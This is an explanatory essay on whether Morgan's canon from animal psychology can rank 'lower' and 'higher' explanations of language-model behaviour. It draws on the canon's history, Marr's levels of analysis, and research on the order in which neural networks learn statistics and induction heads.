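# What counts as a "lower" psychological explanation for an artificial system

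## What does Morgan's canon say, and why does an AI system pose a problem for it?

Morgan's canon is, roughly, the rule that an investigator should not explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental process if a lower one would explain it. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed it as a basic principle for the young science of animal minds in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, first published in 1894, and it still figures in most arguments about what animals understand. Researchers now face the same sort of choice with artificial systems. When a language model, a program that produces text, solves a logic puzzle, one observer may conclude that it reasoned and another that it matched the puzzle to similar ones. Applying the canon here requires knowing which of the two explanations is lower, and Morgan took that ranking from evolution.

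### The rule and the dog

Morgan's canon, as worded in 1894, forbids interpreting an action "as the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical [mental] faculty" when a faculty "which stands lower in the psychological scale" would also account for it. By the 1903 edition, Morgan had doubts about the word "faculty", which suggested a mind split into separate departments, and reworded the canon. The second version says that nobody should explain an animal's activity by higher psychological processes if they can fairly explain it by "processes which stand lower in the scale of psychological evolution and development". Morgan added that the higher explanation stays open if there is already independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

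The best-known illustration is Morgan's fox terrier, Tony. When Tony wanted to go out into the road, he put his head under the latch of an iron gate, lifted it, and waited for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched this habit form, but a passer-by would have supposed that the dog knew what the latch was for. At first Tony ran up and down a low wall beside the gate for three or four minutes at a time, pushing his head between the bars in different places to look at the road. Once, he happened to lift the latch with his head. He pulled back and had begun looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate moving and bolted. From then on, Morgan waited at each outing for Tony to lift the latch himself. It took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings before the dog went straight to the right gap.

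Morgan considered two explanations of the trick once Tony had learned it. The first was that Tony had come to associate a place with an act through experience, so the sight of the gate prompted him to put his head there, though he had no idea why it worked. The second was that he had formed a general conception of a means and applied it to an end. Morgan called the first kind of behavior intelligent and the second rational. He ranked reason above intelligence, so he followed his canon and chose the first explanation.

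Much of the evidence here was the history of the habit. A dog that had understood the latch after the lucky accident should have gone straight to it the next day. The slow improvement doesn't quite settle the matter, since a dog could fumble for weeks and then understand. But Morgan also tested Tony with a rubber ball thrown into the corner between two walls. Tony learned a short cut to the left to catch the rebound. When Morgan then bounced the ball off the other wall, the dog ran left as before and searched for eleven minutes. Tony never learned, up to his death, to tell from the direction of the throw where the ball would go. He behaved like a dog that had learned what to do in that place but not how balls bounce. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, read the canon chiefly as a demand for this kind of patient study, though what Morgan meant by it is disputed.

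### What is inside a language model

An artificial neural network is a large piece of arithmetic built out of small, similar units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*'s are the inputs. The weights *w* and the offset *b* are parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, and a large model has billions of them. A training program sets their values automatically. It starts them at random, runs the network on an example, measures the error, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

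For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error is −log *p*, which is zero if the model was certain of that token and very large if it treated the token as nearly impossible. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding good answers to questions and problems. They know exactly what they trained it to do, but not exactly how it does it. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe that computer scientists have built systems they do not understand.

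Most current language models are transformers, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds some information from the lists at earlier positions to the list at each position, in amounts that depend on what the lists contain. Units of the kind just described then process the result. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

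A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input to the next pass through the model's layers, so the text serves as scratch paper for calculations too long for a single pass. The text is still output, and it may poorly describe the computation in the layers.

Someone who explains behavior by a mechanism identifies the parts and operations inside the system that produce it. Someone who explains it by a representation makes a more specific claim, that the system has an internal state that carries information about something and uses the state because it carries that information. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and trips a switch, so the bend represents the temperature. The faded wallpaper behind the thermostat carries information about years of sunlight, but the fading isn't a representation because nothing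 in the house uses that information. In a neural network, a representation would be a pattern of activity across many units. To find one, researchers look for a pattern that varies with the thing in question, then alter the pattern and see whether the output changes to match. The two explanations of Tony's behavior also differ in whether they include a representation. The rational explanation includes a representation of how the latch is related to the opening of the gate, and the other explanation doesn't.

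### Explanations at different levels

Two explanations of the same behavior can be compatible. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for systems that process information, and he illustrated them with a cash register. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, calls Marr's account of explanation the most influential in the field.

The computational level concerns "what the device does and why", a phrase that Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) quote from Marr's book of 1982. The register adds. It adds, and does not multiply, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: the order of the items makes no difference to the total, an item that costs nothing leaves the total alone, and a refund cancels a purchase. At the algorithmic level the question is by what steps it adds. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes from the University of Edinburgh,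 gives the method that children learn, which starts with the rightmost digits and carries when a sum exceeds 9. The implementation level is the hardware, here wires and transistors. A register full of gears could follow the same steps. (Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four levels, with an extra one between the algorithm and the hardware. Three became standard.)

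It would be silly to say that the register doesn't really add because it only switches transistors, and many deflating remarks about AI have this form. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue that calling language models "just next-token predictors" needs more justification than it usually gets. In Marr's terms, the phrase names the task the model was trained to do. It leaves open which algorithm performs the task, and predicting the last line of a detective story might take a lot of working out. "It predicts the next token" is therefore no lower than "it reasons", because the first describes the task and the second describes how the model does it. The canon applies only where explanations compete, and for language models these are mostly rival accounts of the algorithm.

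### Where the ranking came from

They do compete in experiments from 2024 that Ku and colleagues describe. Researchers asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. Anyone who saw only the lists of 30 letters would have credited the model with counting, much as the passer-by credited Tony with understanding latches.

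It is unclear which explanation of GPT-4's answer is the lower one. The model may have counted the letters one by one, with the answer shifting toward a familiar number at the end. Or it may have roughly estimated the length and combined that estimate with how common each number is. A statistician would recognize the second process as Bayesian inference, the weighing of evidence against prior expectation, and few people would put that at the bottom of a scale of minds, even though a rough estimate sounds humbler than a count. Morgan ranked trial and error below reason because of what he believed about the history of animals, and no such history ranks the two accounts of GPT-4.

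Morgan openly acknowledged that his canon depends on evolution. He answered the objection that if we must interpret animal minds through our own, we should do so without reservation. He replied that this might be fair "apart from evolution", but that evolution has produced grades of organisms with increasingly complex bodies and activities, that mental complexity increases along with them, and that human beings are the highest point so far. Because higher faculties evolve out of lower ones, any given animal may have stopped at a stage before the higher ones appeared.

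Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, identify two assumptions behind Morgan's argument. An organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. The argument seems to need both. The first implies that at least as many species have the lower faculty as have the higher. But this doesn't help us decide whether a given animal has only the lower faculty or both, because most animals with the lower one might also have the higher. The second assumption gives a reason to favor the lower faculty alone, because if the lower faculty already produces the behavior, the higher one could not have evolved for the advantage of producing it.

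Neither assumption carries over easily to a transformer. Engineers reuse designs and data from one model to the next, but they commonly start a new model's parameters from random values, so there is no line of simpler minds that each passed on what it had and added a little. A network with a higher capacity also need not have the lower ones. A model can write out a proof and have no counterpart of hunger, or of finding its way around a yard. The assumption about advantage fits a bit better, since training favors changes that reduce error. But a network might reduce the same error in several different ways, and the fact that they all reduce it doesn't determine which is lower. Placing human beings at the top is also difficult, because a model may outdo most people at one task and fail at another that a child finds easy.

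Morgan anticipated a version of this difficulty in an analogy about clocks. He imagined a chronometer with a mind that has to interpret other timepieces by what it knows of its own works. If it may open them up, it can draw conclusions about other chronometers with some confidence. But when it opens a kitchen clock and finds weights and a pendulum where it has a spring and a balance wheel, it declines to give an opinion. Morgan applied this lesson to insects and limited the book to the higher vertebrates. The difficulty is greater for a transformer, which, unlike an ant, has no nerve cells and shares no ancestor with us.

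An AI system's use of language makes the problem worse in one respect. For Morgan, language lets people tell each other about their inner states to the extent that they are built alike, but a model produces such reports without being built like a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the habit of perceiving a human-like mind in text that is not sufficient evidence of one "linguistic pareidolia", but allows that some psychological descriptions of machines may still be right. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats the study of AI systems as an extension of comparative psychology, and lists memory, training history, embodiment and motivation among their differences from organisms. If comparative psychology does extend to AI systems, Morgan's canon needs a new scale for ranking their psychological processes as higher or lower.

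### What could replace it

Several replacements are on offer:

- A process is lower if networks acquire it earlier in training.
- The lower explanation is the one that a network with fewer parameters could carry out.
- Explanations rank by description length, the number of bits it takes to write each one down in a fixed code.
- An explanation is lower if it posits fewer representations.
- The less a process resembles human thought, the lower it is.
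- Computer scientists sort problems by the kind of machine needed to solve them, and a process that a weaker machine could run counts as lower.
- The lower explanation is the most economical description that still predicts the behavior, whether it speaks of beliefs and goals or of parts and operations.

Any of these would have to rank the explanations before the test. Otherwise, an investigator could wait for the result and call the surviving explanation the lower one, and the canon would rule out nothing.

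The scale should also be measurable, so that two people who disagree about a model can work out the ranking separately and get the same answer. Morgan's own scale was weak on this point because it gave no numbers to compare. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 1998) describes it as an implicit hierarchy of processes.

The hardest thing to supply is a reason to think that lower explanations are more often true. Write *L* and *H* for the lower and higher explanations and *B* for the behavior. By the rules of probability,

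P(*L* | *B*) / P(*H* | *B*) = [P(*B* | *L*) / P(*B* | *H*)] × [P(*L*) / P(*H*)]

The left side is how much more probable *L* is than *H* after someone has observed the behavior. The first ratio on the right compares how strongly each explanation led us to expect that behavior. The canon applies when both explain it equally well, which makes this ratio 1. Any preference for *L* must then come from the last ratio, which compares how probable the two explanations were before the observation. For animals, Morgan's account of evolution was supposed to show that *L* was more probable at that stage. An appeal to simplicity would not have been enough, since Morgan denied that an explanation is true because it is simple. A scale can also meet the other two requirements and still fail this one. For example, alphabetical order ranks explanations in advance and gives everyone the same ranking, but it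 gives no reason to think that the explanations ranked first are more likely to be true.

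## What did "higher" and "lower" mean for animals?

Morgan ordered his scale by evolution but took its levels from the human mind. Thomas traces these levels through the chapters of Morgan's 1894 book. The lowest is association, in which one experience calls up another that accompanied or resembled it. Next is sense-experience, the practical know-how an animal builds up from what has worked before. Morgan called behavior at this level "intelligent", which in his day meant only that the animal did better because of its past experience. Above that is the perception of relations, in which the animal perceives how two things relate as well as the things themselves. Conceptual thought comes next, and reason is at the top.

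Morgan then asked how high on the psychological scale animals reach. He thought he could explain all their ordinary activities without supposing that they perceive relations, and he thought they probably do not reason. Both conclusions depended heavily on the canon. Morgan admitted at the end of the book that if anyone showed good reason to reject the canon, his argument would fail too.

George Romanes, a friend of Morgan's and a protégé of Darwin, used three levels, from lowest to highest: reflex, instinct and reason. He counted everything that an individual animal learns from experience as reason, as Fitzpatrick and Goodrich explain. Tony's trick with the latch would therefore count as reason for Romanes and as intelligence for Morgan, even if the two men agreed on every fact about how the dog learned it. Morgan found Romanes's scheme consistent but unusable, because it relied on very fine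 distinctions, such as the one between conscious and unconscious action.

They also disagreed about what a dog knows about food. Romanes credited dogs with a general idea of "good-for-eating", separate from any particular food. *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* (Curry, 2023) recounts Morgan's reply that a dog only has to recognize particular things as good to eat. Considering the quality by itself takes a further power of analysis, and Morgan knew of no independent evidence that dogs have it. Ranking recognition below the general idea is quite convincing here, because it is hard to see how a dog could think about edibility in general if it couldn't tell that a bone was edible.

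Morgan held that mental faculties form a ladder, so an animal with a higher faculty also has the lower ones. His method encouraged this idea. A psychologist was first to study their own mind by introspection, then observe the animal, and finally interpret its behavior in terms of what introspection had revealed. Karin-D'Arcy (2005) points out in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology* that other species are therefore assumed to have the same range of mental functions as people, though perhaps without the higher ones. The only thing left to find out about an animal is how far up the range it reaches. This leaves no room for a sophisticated ability that people lack, and it makes "higher" mean "more human" from the start.

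### Fewer processes or fewer evolutionary changes

According to Halina's *Morgan's Canon* (2026), most researchers now treat the canon as a parsimony rule but disagree about what to minimize. On one view, the lower explanation is the one that posits fewer cognitive processes.

Thomas compares two explanations of how an animal solves an oddity task, in which it has to choose the object that differs from the others. The animal might have a concept of oddity, or it might have formed a learning set, a general habit of using the result of the first choice in each new problem to guide the later ones. By Thomas's count, the learning set requires three memory components and the concept requires the same three plus one more. But he thought it was better to decide between them by looking at the animal's first choice with new objects. An animal that has only the learning set has to guess on that choice,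 while an animal with the concept should beat chance. In a 1988 experiment, Thomas and a colleague found good evidence of the learning set and none of the concept. This agreed with the count, but the conclusion rested on the animals' first choices.

Another answer is to prefer the explanation that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. The philosopher Elliott Sober borrowed this idea from cladistics, a method biologists use to choose between possible family trees. If close relatives such as humans and chimpanzees behave alike, a single mechanism inherited from their common ancestor may explain the behavior in both, whereas two different mechanisms would have had to evolve separately.

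Suppose that people and chimpanzees both learn to get food out of an apparatus, and that their other relatives do not. People do it by causal learning, which in this example consists of two processes, *P* for identifying what causes what and *Q* for choosing an action on that basis. A chimpanzee could do it the same way, or by a single process *R*, a habit of pulling at things that look a certain way. Suppose also that the more distant ancestors of both species had none of these processes.

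| How the chimpanzee does it | Processes used by the chimpanzee | Evolutionary changes in all |
|---|---|---|
| By *P* and *Q*, as people do | 2 | 2 (*P* and *Q*, in the common ancestor) |
| By *R* | 1 | 3 (*P* and *Q* on the human line, *R* on the chimpanzee line) |

Counting processes makes *R* the lower explanation, while counting evolutionary changes favors *P* and *Q*. The canon therefore gives opposite answers for the same behavior and evidence.

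Counting evolutionary changes is better justified than counting processes in the chimpanzee. If every change has the same small probability ε and the changes are independent, the first history has a probability of about ε² and the second about ε³. If ε is one in ten, the first is ten times as probable. The number of processes in the chimpanzee doesn't support a similar conclusion unless each process is itself improbable. So the better-justified count can favor the explanation that Morgan would have called higher.

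It doesn't always do so. If *R* is ordinary associative learning, which is far older than the apes, it requires no new change. Both accounts then require two changes, because *P* and *Q* each evolved once, whether before the two lines split or after. Karin-D'Arcy also objects that researchers tend to start from the human case. When an experiment finds no difference between apes and people, she argues, the sound conclusion is that people are acting like apes. In the example, people might be using *R* as well, which would require only a single change in the common ancestor. The cladistic argument favors a shared mechanism, but a researcher must already know how people do the task to conclude that this mechanism is the sophisticated one.

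### Association first

Many psychologists put associative learning at the bottom of the scale, and imagination or an understanding of other minds nearer the top. An associative explanation says that the animal has learned through experience to link a stimulus with an outcome, or an action with a reward. Halina notes that people often call associative learning simple because it is widespread. It appears in nearly all vertebrates and in some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish. If a researcher already knows that a species learns by association, it seems reasonable to rule out an associative explanation before considering a rarer ability.

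This argument is at least the right kind, because it is about probability. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, thinks it begs the question. Citing a 2014 paper by Irina Meketa, he objects that it is unclear how much animal behavior associative learning explains. Some researchers doubt that the traditional models can account even for standard conditioning experiments. An associative explanation may also need more assumptions about the animal's past, since every association has to come from some experience.

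It is also hard to say which explanations are associative. Scrub jays store food, and they may come back later and move it if another jay was watching. The bird may reason that the onlooker remembers the place and means to steal the food, or it may just have learned that food tends to disappear when other jays are around. *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* (Voudouris, Cheke and Halina) describes a third possibility from a 2012 simulation, in which the presence of other birds raises stress and stress makes the bird store food more often. The simulated bird behaved like real ones in the laboratory. Stress is neither a learned association nor a belief about another mind, so it has no obvious place on a scale that runs from association to cognition, even though it may sound lower than either of the other explanations.

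Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, suggests that the line between associative and cognitive explanations is hard to draw because comparative psychologists often arrive at a hypothesis by analogy, either with human psychology or with associative learning theory. On this view, the two labels indicate where the hypothesis came from, not two basic kinds of process.

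### A guard against seeing people in animals

On another reading, the canon protects against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to animals, and "lower" means roughly "less like us" rather than "simpler". Thomas objects that Morgan cannot have meant this, since his whole method was to reason by analogy from introspection to animals. The historian Gregory Radick argues that the canon began as a version of the doctrine that reason requires language, and that animals therefore cannot reason. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich think this is only part of the explanation.

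Fitzpatrick distinguishes four versions of the canon, which differ in how strongly they guard against higher explanations. Some behaviorists took it as a ban on mental explanations of animal behavior. Other researchers adopt the lower explanation whenever the data fit both. More cautious researchers don't accept the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower one, but they can remain undecided between the two. Some teachers use the canon only to warn students about past mistakes such as the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. Curry defends a mild version and compares the canon to a Quaker gun, a log that an army sets up to look like a cannon, which can't hurt anyone but makes the other side hesitate.

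The ban begs the question by assuming that mental processes are uniquely human. Adopting the lower explanation by default is harder to justify than withholding judgment. Fitzpatrick argues that if researchers attribute too much to animals on thin evidence, they can correct this by staying neutral. A standing preference for the lower explanation makes them more likely to attribute too little, an error Frans de Waal named anthropodenial. Morgan himself wavered between adopting the lower explanation and only declining the higher one.

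### The argument that Clatterbuck and Sober find in Morgan

Morgan's stated reason for the canon is that an animal may have stopped short of the higher faculties. This seems rather weak, since the animal may also have those faculties, and nothing so far makes their absence more likely. Another common objection, which Curry reports and accepts, is that talk of higher and lower faculties reflects a misunderstanding of natural selection. Evolution branches, and a species on one branch is not an unfinished version of a species on another. Philosophers have generally considered Morgan's argument fatally flawed, but Clatterbuck and Sober disagree. They find two assumptions in Morgan under which a behavior that the lower faculty can produce on its own is no reason to think the animal has the higher one.

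The assumption that an animal with the higher faculty also has the lower one means that the lower faculty is present whichever explanation is right. Explaining behavior by the lower faculty therefore never attributes an extra faculty to the animal. Without this assumption, a researcher could show that the lower faculty would be enough to explain the behavior and still have no reason to think that the animal had it.

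The conclusion covers a single behavior. Dogs might have evolved reason because it helped them deal with other dogs, and the dog might then have used it on the latch too. To conclude that the dog has no reason at all, Morgan would need to explain, by lower faculties, everything its ancestors did that gave them an advantage. This may be why he spends so much of his book going through animals' ordinary activities. It also fits the exception he added in 1903 for independent evidence.

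The assumption that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage is more doubtful. A faculty could arise as a by-product of some other change, such as a larger brain, and bring no advantage at first. It could also outlast the conditions that made it useful. Clatterbuck and Sober need not deny any of this. Their main aim is to show where the argument belongs in Morgan's larger framework, and they say they are not mainly defending the argument or the canon. One can accept their account of Morgan and still agree with *Morgan's Canon Revisited* (Allen-Hermanson, 2005) that the canon, in its original or later forms, has nothing useful to offer the study of animal minds.

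### Is every ranking arbitrary?

The philosopher Tobias Starzak argues that no reading of the canon can work, because whatever scale a researcher chooses, nothing justifies a general preference for explanations at one end of it. Mercado (2016), in a commentary on Starzak's *Interpretations without justification*, compares ranking explanations to ranking faces by beauty. People in different times and places rank faces differently, and under any of these rankings it would be odd to conclude that everyone near the bottom is a better person than everyone near the top.

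The comparison is fair to scales that come with no account of why lower explanations should be true more often. It is less fair to Morgan as Clatterbuck and Sober read him, because his two premises give a reason why an explanation's position on the scale should affect whether we believe it. If those premises are false, his scale fails because he was wrong about evolution, not because it is arbitrary. The cladistic count also has a reason behind it, as long as evolutionary changes are rare. Starzak's argument does count against the habit of keeping Morgan's ranking after giving up the theory that supported it.

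Karin-D'Arcy defends a modernized canon. Her example is a driver who moves off when the light turns green. The driver may understand that the cross traffic has stopped, may be following a learned routine for traffic lights, or may have been conditioned by other drivers' honking. All three explanations predict the same behavior. She advises accepting the most general mechanism that could reasonably explain it, and testing further before moving to a more specialized one. She uses "general" to mean shared by many species, so she can rank explanations without putting humans at the top.

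Mercado objects that there is no evidence for the benefits she claims for this policy, among them deeper investigation, fewer hasty conclusions and some protection from anthropomorphism. Even if the benefits are real, they seem to come from testing the alternatives, so a researcher who ran the same tests on the driver without a starting opinion would get them too. Mercado is not much more hopeful about relying on evidence alone, since the results of animal experiments usually fit several interpretations about equally well. He also allows that a bad principle can help a science progress, so it's hard to tell whether the canon has sped up or slowed the study of animal minds.

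### What comparative psychologists think it means

Until recently, philosophers who argued about how scientists use the canon had little systematic information. In 2025, Voudouris, Farrar, Cheke and Halina published a survey of practitioners on the canon, parsimony, and the distinction between associative and cognitive explanations. Halina's entry describes results from over 200 comparative psychologists. Voudouris and colleagues, citing an earlier manuscript of the survey, give a total of 319 animal behavior researchers, 75 of whom (about 24%) used computational models.

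The respondents most often read the canon as a principle of parsimony. But they did not seem to think that it draws a line between associative and cognitive explanations, which much of the published argument is about. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the journal that published the survey, adds that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly than they used to.

*The hidden side of animal cognition research*, an earlier survey, asked 210 researchers whether the canon is important for interpreting experiments, and over 70% somewhat or strongly agreed. In written comments, many said that it was ambiguous or warned against applying it blindly, and most of those who defended it were really defending an associated principle, such as parsimony or evolutionary relatedness. Those two principles can favor opposite explanations, as they do for the chimpanzee, so researchers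 who agree that the canon is important may still disagree about which explanation is lower.

### Which premises fail for a transformer

Morgan's own argument fails for neural networks, first because a network with a higher capacity need not have the lower ones. Morgan could assume that a dog formed associations whether or not it also had a higher capacity, but someone who explains a transformer's success at logic puzzles by matching may be positing a process that isn't there. His argument also requires the lower process to exist first, leaving the higher one nothing to add. Training adjusts all of a network's parameters together, so the two processes could develop at the same time.

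Counting processes requires an agreed list of what to count, but not an evolutionary history. Thomas could compare three memory components with four because psychologists had already divided memory into kinds. Transformers have no such list. The obvious units, such as layers, are parts of a hardware-like design, and many different processes may share them.

The cladistic argument requires a common ancestor, and a transformer has none with us. It resembles us because it learned from human writing, but writing is the output of human minds, and a system can produce similar output by a different mechanism. The argument might still apply between two models trained further from the same starting model, because they share an ancestor.

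We can prefer an associative explanation by default only if we know that associative learning is common among systems of the kind in question and that it differs from the rival process. The second condition is hard to meet for language models. In the standard mathematical model of conditioning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, the animal strengthens or weakens an association in proportion to its error in predicting what comes next. Training a neural network also works by correcting prediction errors. If that is enough to make the resulting behavior associative, then everything a language model does is associative, including any reasoning, and the label no longer distinguishes an associative explanation from its rival.

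As a guard against anthropomorphism, Morgan's canon rests partly on the premise that observers are inclined to see a person in an animal. This premise still holds for artificial systems, because people are as inclined to see a person in a chatbot as in a dog. But Morgan also assumed that the other mind is a shortened version of the human one, so that whatever is less human must also be lower, and this assumption doesn't carry over. If Radick is right that the canon began as a way of denying reason to creatures without language, then its original premise, that the creature lacks language, is false of a language model.

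## Can the order in which a network learns replace evolutionary order?

A neural network has no line of ancestors of the kind Morgan had in mind, but training changes it in many small steps, and researchers can save copies along the way, called checkpoints, to see what it could do at each point. This suggests a scale on which a process is lower if networks acquire it earlier. Of all the candidate scales, this one is closest to Morgan's own. In a passage that Thomas quotes, Morgan urges caution about higher faculties because an animal may not yet have evolved them from "their lower precursors". Similarly, a half-trained network may have the early processes but lack the later ones.

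Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, takes the comparison with evolution seriously. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she adapts a famous line about biology, saying that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's parameters. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) instead likens the parameters to an individual's body and training to that body's adaptation. This comparison seems to fit better, since training a network is more like Tony's three weeks at the gate than like the evolution of dogs. Morgan's 1903 wording mentions development alongside evolution, so the canon has room for a scale based on individual history. But his argument for the canon relied on natural selection and may not support such a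 scale.

### Simple statistics first

Some of the best evidence for a regular order comes from networks that classify images. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed that networks use low-order statistics of their data before higher-order ones. The lowest-order statistic is an average, such as the mean brightness of each pixel across all pictures of frogs. The next is covariance, which measures how two pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

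They worked out the mathematics for a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. Let *m* be the difference between the averages of the two classes, and *C* the covariance within the classes. The neuron's weights *w* first line up with one direction and then move toward another:

*w* ∝ *m*, then *w* ∝ *C*⁻¹*m*

The second formula adjusts the first to account for how the inputs vary together. Later, fourth-order statistics push the weights closer to the best possible answer. Throughout, the neuron computes the same kind of weighted sum and separates the classes with a straight line. It uses more complex information without its mechanism becoming more complex, so a process that comes early doesn't necessarily have simpler machinery.

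For full-sized networks, Refinetti and colleagues compared CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with three imitations of it. The crudest reproduced only the averages and covariances of each class. The other two, made by image generators, were more realistic. They trained the same network on each set, from the same starting parameters, and tested every version on the real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest imitation did as well as the one trained on real photographs. The networks trained on the better imitations did as well for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The order was the same in several other network designs, and in a network that had already learned from a different image collection.

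Equal accuracy is rather indirect evidence, because two networks can get the same score for different reasons. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test they changed a picture's averages and covariances to match those of another class, for example giving an airplane the statistics of a truck. A network that ignored these statistics would almost never answer "truck", and one that guessed would do so 10% of the time. After 1,024 training steps, one type of network chose the new class more than 40% of the time, but the effect then faded. Late in training, networks often did worse than chance at classifying synthetic images that had only the low-order statistics of a class, though they had classified such images well earlier.

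### From word pairs to copying

In text, the simplest statistics are *n*-gram frequencies, which measure how often each run of *n* tokens occurs. A model that uses only single-token frequencies will favor "the" everywhere, while one that uses pair frequencies will favor "York" after "New". Belrose and colleagues proved that *n*-gram frequencies correspond exactly to averages, covariances and so on, once each token is coded as a list of numbers. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on nonsense text in which only the token or pair frequencies were realistic. The models predicted this text best after between 64 and 256 training steps, then got worse until about step 1,000. The larger models later improved again, apparently because they had begun to infer the nonsense's statistics from the passage they were given.

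In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) checked the order much more widely, comparing 1,418 checkpoints from models of three designs, one of them the transformer. In every case the models' predictions came to resemble single-word frequencies first, then pair frequencies, and so on up to runs of five words. As the resemblance to longer runs grew, the resemblance to shorter ones shrank. Three quantities (a word's frequency, its five-word-run probability and its similarity in meaning to the context) explained 86% to 98% of the variation in predictions at the peak, and still explained at least half at the end of training. Simple explanations can therefore account for much of what the models predict, though the largest models had already begun to do better on standard tests as the fit declined.

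Models later learn to copy patterns from their input text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in which two attention heads work together. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer. Suppose a passage contains the made-up words "blick tove" and later "blick" again. The first head has marked each position with the token before it. The second, the induction head, finds the position marked "blick", which holds "tove", and makes "tove" more likely as the next token. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, in models of every size with more than one layer.

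Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed the whole sequence of learning in a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated how freely the parameters could vary without raising the error, and treated plateaus in that estimate as boundaries between stages. The model learned common pairs of tokens in the first stage and longer *n*-grams in the second. Heads that look at the previous token formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that nobody determined the main change in the fifth. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) supports the broad picture with a different method, describing a statistical phase followed by one in which the model forms interpretable features, with the more complex ones arriving later.

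*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that an induction circuit can do much the same thing as older *n*-gram programs, which blend counts from longer and shorter runs of words. This makes it harder to see the step from word pairs to copying as a step from statistics to rules. The main difference may be that copying uses counts from the current passage, while the earlier word-pair process uses counts from the training data.

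### Does the later process include the earlier one?

None of these studies is about Morgan's canon, so using their results to test his argument is this report's inference. On Clatterbuck and Sober's reading, the argument requires that anything with the higher faculty also has the lower one. If networks never lost anything they had learned, the order of learning would guarantee this, because every checkpoint with the later process would also have the earlier one.

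But networks do lose structures they learned earlier. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra lists several ways an early structure can relate to the finished model. A later structure may depend on it, as a complex eye depends on earlier light sensitivity. The two may compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell loses sharpness of vision. Or the early structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone.

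Morgan needs later mechanisms to depend on earlier ones, but the clearest example of this dependence is of little use to his canon. An induction head needs a previous-token head to work. But a previous-token head can't copy a pattern on its own, so it is part of the induction-head explanation rather than a rival to it. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) does describe competition, in small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic). Several representations of the numbers start to form, and only three to five survive.

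Word-pair prediction has the strongest case for inclusion, because it is a complete way of predicting text and it seems to persist. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched fully trained models for a small set of parameters that would predict from word pairs when all the others were set to zero. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the parameters they searched were enough to match pair-based predictions closely (a correlation of 0.96). When they removed such sets, the models produced incoherent text that repeated a single common token, while removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect.

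So a process can disappear from a model's behavior but remain in its parameters, though not necessarily unchanged. Chang and Bergen found that they needed more parameters to recover the pair-based predictions equally well late in training, and they suggest that the model had partly adapted the old parameters to subtler predictions. Removal tests also need careful interpretation. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* raises the possibility that a structure is no longer useful but has become entangled with the rest of the network, so removing it would still do damage.

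### Does training add only what helps?

Morgan's other assumption, that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage, has a fairly exact counterpart in training. A language model gives each token a score before it computes probabilities. If the correct next token has probability *p*, the error (−log *p*) falls at a rate of 1 − *p* as that token's score rises. This rate is 0.5 when a process learned early gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 when it gives the token a probability of 0.99. Training therefore puts little pressure on a model to develop a second mechanism for a behavior it already produces reliably.

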